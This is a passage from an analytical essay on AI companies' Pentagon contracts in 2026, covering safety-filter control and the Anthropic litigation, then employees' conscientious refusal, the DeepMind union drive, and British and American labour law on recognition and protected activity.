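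Even a clear prohibition would be difficult to enforce. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but only after the forbidden use had taken place. A supplier also might not be able to withdraw its model when it most wanted to. The *Washington Post* reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

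Control of the safety filters may matter more than the contract wording, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, behind safeguards that it operates and updates, with the involvement of its own security-cleared staff. Bullock reads Google's terms as requiring the company to remove a safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's published extracts do not include such a duty or specify what happens if its filters block a use that the "any lawful use" clause permits. Altman told staff that he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He was relying on commercial bargaining power, which could weaken if a competitor offered a comparable model with fewer restrictions.

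The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. A contract document released to The Intercept described versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft, and that it had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the version signed on 27 February before releasing it.

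Google's terms look weaker on the available evidence, but Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the assurances.

### Who should set the limits

Defense officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security, especially during a race with China. They also worried that Anthropic might start questioning a particular use at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied it would do. The second worry has merit, because a commander cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might switch off mid-operation. But Anthropic had asked to fix two limits in advance, and limits that both sides already understand are less disruptive than an argument during a mission.

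Altman argued more broadly that unelected executives should not have as much power as a democratically elected government. He also said he would rely on technical safeguards over contract wording if he had to choose. OpenAI said it also signed because the military needed strong models as potential adversaries adopted AI, and because it hoped to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve its label. OpenAI's preference for safeguards it can operate itself is reasonable, and in this respect its deal may protect the red lines better than a promise alone. The same argument is a much weaker defence of Google, which has agreed to adjust its filters on request.

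Google's stated position was close to its employees' demands in February. A spokesperson told Axios the company supported a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The dispute was about whether Google should insist on limits it could enforce, which was harder once its competitors had accepted "any lawful use".

Some critics of military AI also dislike companies setting the limits. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that decisions about targeting and safeguards in war are ultimately the duty of states. Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should settle these questions, because contracts bind only the parties that sign them and the public has no say in the terms. This is the best long-term answer, but Congress was far from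 passing limits on military AI when Google signed, so employees who wanted limits that spring had no one more accessible to ask than their employers.

### The courts and the contracts by December 2026

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found one of the designations unlawful. She ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The OpenAI and Google employees had emphasised a different argument, about competitiveness, so there is little sign that their brief decided the case.

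On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised. This reasoning should also worry staff at other labs. OpenAI relies on its power to update its own safeguards, and officials could describe that power as the same kind of risk if they had a dispute with the company.

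Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, a legal commentator thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

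The Pentagon was still using Claude in late April, but by September, with the litigation unfinished, officials expected to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The designation's direct scope is narrower than Hegseth's threats suggested. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered customers' use of Claude only in work done directly under Pentagon contracts, which left most of Anthropic's business unaffected.

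## Refusing to work on a project

Employees who cannot change a contract may still be able to keep their own work out of it. In a conscientious refusal, they stay in the job but openly tell their managers that they object to a task on moral grounds and will not do it. The managers can then reassign, change or drop the task. An engineer who deliberately works slowly has accepted the task and is hiding the objection. A saboteur also accepts the task but spoils the result, which may endanger people who rely on the system. Resignation is as open as refusal, but it ends the job. Rotblat, Parnas and Kalinowski all left their posts, so none of them refused in this sense.

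In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished conscientious refusal from civil disobedience, which is a public attempt to change a law or policy. People who refuse may only want to avoid taking part in something they think is wrong, without hoping to stop it. The nine Google engineers who refused to build the "air gap" seem to have wanted more than to avoid taking part.

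### The Group of Nine

In early 2018, engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security tool that keeps a customer's data on hardware physically separate from other computers on the network. National security agencies particularly want this separation, and the engineers doubted that Google should use its technology to help the government wage war. The story became public that June. Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) describes the engineers as influential members of the division whose refusal surprised their superiors.

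Sources disagreed about what the engineers achieved. One said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, and another said the group got the feature's scope reduced. According to the Gulf Times reprint of the story, current and former employees also called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests over Maven. The refusal could have lost Google business, since Google was already behind Amazon and Microsoft in security clearances. But the feature was not very difficult to build, and Google could easily have found other engineers to do it.

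Google eventually offered such a product. In May 2025 it said the Defense Department had authorised its air-gapped appliance for classified work and customers could use Gemini even at the Top Secret level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The nine engineers therefore at most delayed the work, and it is impossible to tell how much of those seven years was due to them.

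### The argument for refusing

The moral case for refusal has three premises:

1. The work contributes to a serious wrong.
2. Anyone who knowingly contributes to a serious wrong is partly responsible for it.
3. People may decline to do what would make them partly responsible for a serious wrong.

If all three are true, the employee may decline the work. The claim that the employer must keep someone who declines also depends on the premise that employers should accept a reasonable burden to respect their employees' consciences.

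Most disputes at AI companies are about whether the work contributes to a wrong. Someone who accepts Microsoft's case for supplying a democracy's armed forces will not think it does, and may resent doing a refuser's share. But a company does not have to decide who is right before letting someone step aside. Many countries with conscription have excused pacifists from fighting without accepting pacifism.

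Philosophers disagree about the second premise. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a collective wrong when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. He uses the example of the bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the result. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree, depending on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. On their view, someone who dislikes the purpose but knowingly helps can still be complicit.

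The third premise is the easiest to accept, although how much employees can fairly ask of their employer depends partly on what they agreed to when they took the job. An engineer who joins a missile company has little ground for complaint when asked to work on missiles. Researchers at DeepMind have a better case. An employee wrote in a ZNetwork article that many of them had joined because they believed in the lab's mission of building AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

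### "Someone else will do it"

Bernard Williams gave the classic example of this objection in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A person who cares only about consequences should tell George to accept. Williams thought this answer overlooked the special responsibility people have for their own actions, as opposed to other people's.

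In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill argues that it can be right to take a lucrative job in a morally controversial industry and give the money away, partly because someone else would otherwise do the same work and probably donate less.

The objection that someone else will do the work is often correct. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Google now has its air gap. This weakens a refusal meant only to stop the work, but not one meant to avoid taking part in it. It also weakens management's reasons for insisting, because the company loses little by excusing someone whose colleague can easily do the task. If nobody else can do it, the company has a stronger reason to insist, but the refusal might then prevent the harm.

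George's case raises a more serious worry for AI staff, that their replacements may do the job worse. If a careful OpenAI researcher refuses to work on safeguards for the company's Pentagon models, the work is left to others, who may be less willing to argue with the customer. Refusing is therefore a better choice when the task is to build something harmful than when it is to limit the harm.

### Is a model trainer too remote from the use?

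Many people contribute to a general-purpose model, and most of them never meet the customer. In a 1975 essay on the excuse that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. By the same reasoning, a researcher who improves a targeting system cannot escape responsibility just because the improvement is tiny.

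However, the bandits know what they are doing and mean to do it. A researcher who improves a model for every customer does not intend any one customer's wrong, and under Kutz's account is probably not complicit in it. Lepora and Goodin would ask how much the researcher knew. Before the employer signs a military contract, the researcher may know very little. After it has signed one and the press has reported it, ignorance is a much weaker excuse.

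Most people draw a line somewhere between making a general material and making a weapon. The US Supreme Court considered such a line in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit after his employer closed the foundry where he worked and moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He said he could in good conscience help produce steel that might end up in weapons, but could not make turrets. The Court declined to call his line unreasonable and ruled that Indiana had to pay him unemployment benefits. An AI employee could draw a similar line between building a general model, which is closer to producing steel, and adapting one to choose targets, which is closer to making turrets.

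### Sofia Liguori's resignation from DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, felt responsible for Google's military work although she was even further from it than a model trainer. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her role as she learned about Google's Nimbus contract with Israel. The day after Google announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her last day was 20 October.

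While she was still employed, Liguori complained that Google answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she told Bloomberg (quoted in IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), she resigned because the military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions that could kill people within seconds.

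Her objections went beyond human oversight, so a stronger clause on it might not have kept her at the company. In her resignation letter she wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to have a net positive effect on society, and that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would be "a net evil". She also said in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that AI is most dangerous when it works exactly as designed.

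Liguori thought her grid research made Google look good, and described herself as part of the company's "ethics washing". She did not claim that the research helped anyone choose targets. Improving a company's image is a weaker kind of complicity than building a weapon, but it is harder to avoid while staying in the job. She had no military task to refuse, and any useful work she did could improve Google's reputation. If her reasoning is right, leaving was the only way to stop contributing. The same reasoning would apply to colleagues who work on medicine or weather forecasting, many of whom evidently disagree, since they have stayed.

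According to EconoTimes, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Those principles call for human oversight, but Liguori also worried about who could check that it took place, and complained that companies were "giving away any monitoring power". Reviewing contracts before signing them does not address this complaint, because Google cannot monitor its models on classified networks. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, had resigned earlier in October and told the BBC that the company's governance was insufficient for military and classified uses.

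Liguori's contract barred her for life from criticising Google, and she broke that clause by speaking out. An executive later told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Ette Media. She won more freedom for other critics, but the Pentagon agreement did not change.

### What protects a refuser

Professional codes of ethics support an employee's refusal to work on a harmful project. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's code (2018), computing professionals should avoid harm, but its examples are of unjustified harm, so it does not settle whether helping an army counts as such harm. The code of the IEEE, the largest engineering society, puts the public's safety, health and welfare first. Both societies can discipline their members, but neither can stop a company from firing an employee who refuses.

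Some employers let employees who object to a project move to other work, as Microsoft said in 2018 that it would. Such a policy suits people with a clearly defined assignment, but it usually depends on a manager's goodwill. The press rarely reports these transfers, so it is hard to know how often managers agree to them.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The usual test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which an employee relied on his belief about climate change. The belief must:

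- be genuinely held;
- be more than an opinion based on the information available at present;
- concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour;
- be cogent, serious and important;
- be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with other people's dignity and rights.

A conviction that it is always wrong to help kill civilians might pass. The view that Google negotiated a bad contract probably would not.

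An employee who refuses work because of a protected belief can still lose a discrimination claim. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2009 that her council could require her to do so because it had a legitimate policy of equal treatment. An AI researcher's refusal would not deny a service to a minority, so an employer would need a different justification. But the researcher might still lose even if a colleague could do the work, since Ladele's colleagues could have covered for her too.

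In a current claim against Google, a former DeepMind engineer says the company discriminated against him for his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), published by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports him. He had distributed flyers and emailed colleagues. Booth (2026) reported in the *Guardian* that Google DeepMind disputes his account, and that Google had concluded he resigned, which he denies. Because the case concerns protest, a victory could help establish that the belief is legally protected without giving anyone the right to refuse a task.

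American staff are in a weaker position. Nearly every state follows at-will employment, which lets a company dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid. Federal law requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would be a substantial burden, and the agency that enforces this law also counts moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. A Quaker who refuses all weapons work therefore has a much better claim than a colleague who objects to the Trump administration's policies.

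State courts sometimes protect employees whose dismissal violates public policy, but a New Jersey case shows the limits of that protection. Grace Pierce, a physician at a drug company, refused to keep working on a medicine for children because it contained saccharin. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the state's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but it ruled against Pierce because personal morals alone did not give her a right to keep her job while refusing the research.

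Medical staff have much firmer rights to refuse certain procedures. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to participate in an abortion to which they have a conscientious objection, except where treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In the United States, the Church Amendments protect staff at federally funded institutions who refuse to assist with abortions or sterilisations, and also cover some federally funded research. Legislators named the work in advance, so a nurse does not have to argue that refusing an abortion is reasonable, but no comparable law names military AI.

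A law that let AI workers refuse projects on grounds of conscience might not help the people who train general models. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who had asked to be excused from supervising and supporting staff who carried out abortions. It held that the Abortion Act's right to refuse covers only people who take part in a "hands-on" capacity. Under a similar rule, a researcher who improves a general model probably could not refuse the work, even though an engineer who adapts the model for targeting could.

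### The clause DeepMind organisers want

DeepMind staff want an agreement that lets them refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, which the law does not entitle them to do. Fortune (2026) describes their demand as an individual right, and Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* reports that they want to abstain from work that violates their ethical or moral beliefs. Organisers gave Steinhorn examples such as technology that may enable governments to kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

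The broader wording covers more conscientious objections, but managers would find it difficult to plan around, since employees could cite it against almost any customer. A clause limited to listed uses would be more predictable, but it would help only employees who knew what their work would be used for.

Suppose a researcher improves image recognition in a general model such as Gemini, and an army later uses the model to identify targets. She could refuse some of her possible tasks much more easily than others.

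| Task | What she knows | Could she refuse it and keep her job? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve recognition for all users | The model has many uses, some possibly military | Hardly, because this is her main work |
| Test the model on aerial photographs for a defence customer | The customer and the likely purpose | Yes, if the clause covers testing |
| Loosen safety filters for a classified network | The customer, but perhaps not the operation | Yes, if the clause covers uses she cannot confirm |
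| Correct errors that the army finds while choosing targets | That the army uses her work for targeting | Yes; this is the clearest case |

Refusing the last three tasks would not remove her earlier improvements from the army's model. Her next general improvement could also reach the army, and this time she would know that it could. She could move to another research team, but a discovery there might go into the same model.

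The clause would therefore need to require Google to tell staff which customers a task is for and, as far as secrecy allows, how those customers intend to use the work. Even then, it would give her control only over work done for a particular customer. The DeepMind employee who wrote for ZNetwork acknowledged that AI can be used in war even if its engineers never intended it, and concluded that only political means could protect them. To stop a general-purpose model from being used for targeting, staff would have to win a limit on what Google sells.

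## Union recognition and what a union may bargain over

DeepMind staff in London hope a union can win a limit on military contracts. Google could leave their 2024 letter about these contracts largely unanswered because no law obliges an employer to reply to a petition. An employer that recognises a union must negotiate with it on certain subjects, though it need not agree to the union's demands. But British law makes only pay, hours and holidays compulsory subjects, so Google would not have to negotiate over military contracts.

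### What a union adds to a petition

Most petitions lose force once managers have answered or ignored them. A union lasts longer because its members pay dues, which fund lawyers, campaigns and full-time officers. Because they work for the union, the officers can criticise a company by name without risking their jobs, while most of the DeepMind organisers speak to reporters anonymously. A union can also call a strike. British employees who strike after a properly run union ballot are legally protected from dismissal, whether or not their employer recognises the union. Recognition also obliges the employer to bargain with the union, which then negotiates for everyone in a defined group, the bargaining unit, including people who never joined.

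A minority union has members, dues and officers but is not recognized by the employer. The best-known example in the technology industry is the Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees founded in January 2021 with the Communications Workers of America. It began with a little over 200 members at a company of more than 130,000 employees, and asked each member for 1% of their pay. Because it did not seek recognition for the whole company, it could start work without winning an election. It could also admit Google's contractors and temporary staff. But Google has no duty to bargain with it, and was free to ignore its 2025 complaint about the weapons pledge.

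To win recognition in the United States, a union usually needs signatures from 30% of the workers in a proposed bargaining unit and then a majority of the votes in an election run by the federal National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). YouTube Music contractors in Texas, a group within the Alphabet Workers Union, voted 41 to 0 for the union in April 2023. Google refused to bargain, arguing that the contractors worked for the outsourcing firm Cognizant. They lost their jobs in February 2024, when Cognizant's contract with Google expired.

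Unions are still rare in American technology. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs are union members, against about 10% of workers elsewhere. High pay and stock options partly explain the difference. Steinhorn also reports that layoffs, insecurity and closer monitoring have made employees at Meta, Google and Microsoft more interested in unions. The DeepMind organisers want to act before employers can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too. But there is little sign yet of large recognised units at the American labs.

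### The DeepMind union drive

Google's British staff had already sought union recognition for more conventional reasons. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes a joint effort by Unite, a large general union, and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) after the company's mass layoffs of 2023. The campaigners were also unhappy with pay, reorganisations and disciplinary procedures. The two unions took a case about Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that rules on recognition, which published its *CAC Outcome* in November 2025. Google still recognised no union in Britain in May 2026.

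The DeepMind union drive started over ethical concerns. It began in February 2025, when Google dropped that pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a *Wired* report. By April, about 300 London staff were seeking to join the CWU, the *Financial Times* reported. Many were concerned about the Israeli military's use of Google's technology, and others worried more generally that AI would strengthen authoritarian governments.

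In early May 2026, a week after Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon, the CWU and Unite asked the company to recognise them. Only CWU members at DeepMind had voted on the request, although news reports described it as a vote to unionise. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that 98% of them backed it. Union members are likely to want recognition, so the figure doesn't show what the rest of the staff think.

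The organisers had four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- the return of the dropped pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

The CWU said the campaign would include protests and "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. One researcher told Nolan that staff wanted a role in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or on Alphabet's board. Google had refused a similar demand for a board seat after the 2018 walkout.

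The unions' letter gave management 10 working days to respond. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) hoped in the letter that the statutory procedure would "not prove necessary", according to Computer Weekly. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined voluntary recognition but offered to meet the unions through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The CWU welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). It also had a legal reason to accept, because a union that turns down an employer's timely proposal to involve Acas cannot apply to the arbitration committee.

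Reuters reported that the offer gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could agree to extend. The unions did not apply to the committee until 12 November. Chadfield told *Wired* that managers had left the matter to personnel staff, who treated it as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and kept communication open.

Meanwhile, a third union, Prospect, which represents many professional and technical workers, won an agreement to recruit at Google's UK offices, including King's Cross. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) links the agreement to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces. The agreement lets Prospect talk to staff across the UK about the benefits of joining, according to *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026),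 but it does not oblige Google to bargain with anyone. This limit helps the DeepMind drive in one respect, because if Google had recognised Prospect for even one worker in the unit that the other two unions wanted, the committee would normally have had to reject their application.

The proposed unit covers roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles according to *Wired*, or 1,200 according to Steinhorn. On the day of the application, organisers emailed all UK staff, urging them to vote in a ballot that the organisers expected within months. On 1 December, Steinhorn described the vote as still to come. The Central Arbitration Committee does not appear to have published a decision to accept the application by early December, and it cannot order a ballot until it accepts. It will probably do so, since its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records that most applications passed this stage, as in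 earlier years.

### How statutory recognition works

British recognition rules changed in April 2026 and again at the end of October, as parts of the Employment Rights Act 2025 came into force. The DeepMind application falls under the newest version, which Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* sets out step by step:

1. The union writes to the employer and names the group it wants to represent. The employer has 10 working days to reply. If it is willing to negotiate, the two sides have another 20.
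2. If this fails, the union applies to the committee. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the proposed unit must belong to the union. The committee has 10 working days to accept or reject the application, but can extend the deadline.
3. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the committee decides, and its first concern must be whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
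4. If more than half the unit are union members, the committee normally grants recognition without a ballot. It must still hold one if it thinks good industrial relations require it, or if it has credible evidence that a significant number of members do not want the union to bargain for them.
5. In a ballot, the union needs a majority of the votes cast. If it loses, it cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years.
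6. The union and the employer then try to agree on a procedure for bargaining. If they fail, the committee imposes one, which a court can enforce.

Only workers who were in the unit on the day the committee received the application count towards the membership tests and can vote, so an employer cannot dilute support by hiring more people afterwards.

The third step can cause long arguments. The CWU branch that organises at DeepMind also represents UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. A dispute there over which managers belonged in the bargaining unit went to a committee hearing on 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). A similar dispute is possible at DeepMind, where many senior researchers lead teams.

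The most important change for large workplaces is that a union now needs only a majority of the votes cast to win a recognition ballot. Until April 2026, the votes in favour also had to equal at least 40% of the whole unit, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, so not voting had nearly the same effect as voting no. Suppose 550 people vote in a unit of 1,000, with 286 for the union and 264 against. The union wins under the present rule with 52% of the votes. Under the old rule, it would have needed 400 votes in favour, or almost 73% of the votes cast.

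The old rule reasonably aimed to stop a small, motivated group from choosing a representative for everyone. However, unlike parliamentary elections, it also counted people who were indifferent or on holiday as opponents. Steinhorn reports that the DeepMind organisers hope more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote and that most of those will say yes. They could meet both aims with 301 yes votes, a quarter of the unit. This would give them legal recognition, but Google might doubt that a union with so little active support could sustain a strike.

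Applying has also become easier. A union once had to show, often with a petition, that a majority of the unit would probably favour recognition. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* confirms that this requirement has gone. To apply, the unions now need 10% of the unit as members, which is 100 people in a unit of 1,000. Ministers can lower this threshold to as little as 2% after consulting.

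### Can a union bargain over ethics?

Winning the ballot would not force Google to discuss its military contracts. Statutory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, plus anything else both sides agree to include. When Google declined the request in May, it described it as a request to bargain over those three subjects. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, Google's lawyers now argue that staff cannot use compulsory bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they work on.

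Google is right on the law. Parliament has kept the compulsory list narrow. After the committee ruled in 2001 that "pay" included an employer's pension contributions, Parliament changed the law in 2004 to exclude them. If the list excludes pensions, it certainly excludes a ban on military sales. DeepMind staff could argue otherwise, on the ground that the company's principles were part of the job they accepted. One told *Wired* that the lab "really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines" when they joined.

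The unions can still raise ethics. British law allows a voluntary agreement to cover how an employer divides work among its staff, so Google could agree to a right of refusal within the usual meaning of collective bargaining. The two sides can also make a wider agreement at almost any point before the ballot and ask the committee to stop the statutory process. A recognised union could also offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for an ethics clause. Google could reject all of these proposals, so the unions would need some way to put pressure on it to agree.

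British law protects a strike only if it arises from a dispute that is wholly or mainly about employment matters, such as terms of work or the allocation of duties. Political protest alone does not qualify. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), the Court of Appeal ruled against a broadcasting union that had threatened to block the transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union could have had a lawful dispute if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

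The DeepMind organisers have asked for a similar term. A research strike to win the right to refuse military work would therefore have a better legal basis than one to end the Pentagon contract, but it would still be risky. In a later case, *Universe Tankships v Laughton*, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated grievance into an employment dispute just by demanding that the employer write it into contracts. Parliament also tightened the definition of such a dispute after *Hearn*. If the union's leaflets were mostly about Gaza and the Pentagon, a judge might conclude that the refusal clause was a pretext.

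Under American law, by contrast, employers must bargain in good faith over mandatory subjects, which are wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". Either side may raise a permissive subject, but neither has to discuss it, and the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) that neither may hold up an agreement by insisting on it. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court decided that an employer did not have to bargain over closing part of its business, even though the closure cost people their jobs, but did have to bargain over the effects on staff. By the same reasoning, a recognised union at Google in the United States probably could not force talks about whether to sell to the Pentagon, but could insist on discussing what happened to employees whom managers moved onto the work.

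| Demand | UK, under statutory recognition | US, under recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Google must bargain | Google must bargain |
| No punishment for refusing a project | Only if Google agrees to discuss it | Google probably must bargain |
| An independent ethics body | Only if Google agrees to discuss it | Probably only if Google agrees |
| No military sales | Only if Google agrees to discuss it | Almost certainly only if Google agrees |

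Even strong unions have struggled to influence what a company makes. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that depended heavily on military orders, published a plan for about 150 alternative products, from kidney machines to wind turbines. They mainly wanted to prevent redundancies, but they also thought engineers should make socially useful things. Lucas already bargained with their unions, and the plan attracted attention around the world. Managers rejected it anyway because they considered the choice of products theirs to make.

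DeepMind's researchers may be harder to replace than Lucas's machinists were. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before resigning, told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that the companies cannot risk strikes, though she did not think one was close. The right to refuse is the organisers' most realistic demand, because it concerns how employees work and Google could grant it without losing a customer.

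### Staff who oppose the union

Google says it has listened to employees who oppose the union as well as those who want one. Reporters have quoted few of the opponents, so it is hard to know how many there are or what they think. A researcher who can negotiate a large pay package alone may see little benefit in collective bargaining. One who supports Google's work for the Pentagon would probably dislike being represented by a union that campaigns against it, and might especially resent a deal that gave up part of a pay rise for an ethics clause. British law does not require anyone to join the union or pay dues, but the union's agreements would normally apply to non-members too.

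Early in the drive, DeepMind's managers reportedly argued that unions were undemocratic. This is a weak objection to a process that ends in a secret ballot, because opponents can vote no. The CWU recently lost a ballot at Apple's store in Cambridge, where it had applied in May 2025 to represent workers. All 88 eligible workers voted, 71 of them against recognition, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). The union complained that Apple had used unfair practices, but the committee rejected the complaint.

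Under the rules that apply to DeepMind, a union no longer has to show that an unfair practice was likely to affect votes. The CWU would still have lost its case at Apple under these rules, because the committee found no unfair practice. The result shows that a union can have enough members to apply for recognition without the support of most of their colleagues.

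## Dismissals, labour law and limits on internal discussion

Few staff at American AI companies have a recognised union, but US labour law still gives most of them some protection when they protest together. Most American employers can otherwise dismiss people at will. The law clearly covers complaints about how a company treats its staff, but it is much less clear whether it covers complaints about what the company makes or whom it sells to, which are the usual subjects of employee activism.

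### What Section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". Crain (2024), in *Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work*, sets out the three questions that the NLRB and the courts ask:

1. Was the activity concerted? A joint petition is, and so is one employee's attempt to start group action.
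2. Was it for mutual aid or protection? It must have some connection to the participants' interests as employees, such as pay, safety or job security.
3. Did the employees lose their protection by being disloyal, breaking the law or behaving abusively?

An employee who thinks a company has punished them for protected activity cannot sue under the Act, but has six months to file a charge with the NLRB. The NLRB's general counsel, whom the president appoints, then decides whether to prosecute. If the employee wins, the board can order reinstatement with back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can take years (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). The Act also excludes supervisors, so most of the directors and vice-presidents who signed the April 2026 letter against Google's classified military work probably had no Section 7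 rights.

The leading case on the second question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Employees at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter at the plant, outside working hours and away from working areas. One part urged readers to oppose putting the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars compulsory union membership, into its constitution. Another criticised the president for vetoing a rise in the minimum wage. The company refused, arguing that these issues had nothing to do with its relationship with the union.

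The Court ruled seven to two for the employees. It held that Section 7 covers employees who try to improve their position through legislators and other outside channels, or who support another company's workers. The Eastex employees already earned more than the proposed minimum wage, but the Court accepted that a higher minimum can push up negotiated pay. It also said that some speech might be "so purely political" or so remote from employees' concerns as employees that the law would not protect it. The Court left the board to decide case by case where that limit lies.

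The Act has usually not protected protests about a product. Crain gives the example of nurses. The Act does not protect them when they complain only for their patients' sake, but it may protect them when they complain about staffing levels, which also affect their own work. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled against newspaper reporters who had campaigned to stop their publisher interfering with the news. The court relied partly on the publisher's free-speech rights and also said that the quality of a product is a matter for management.

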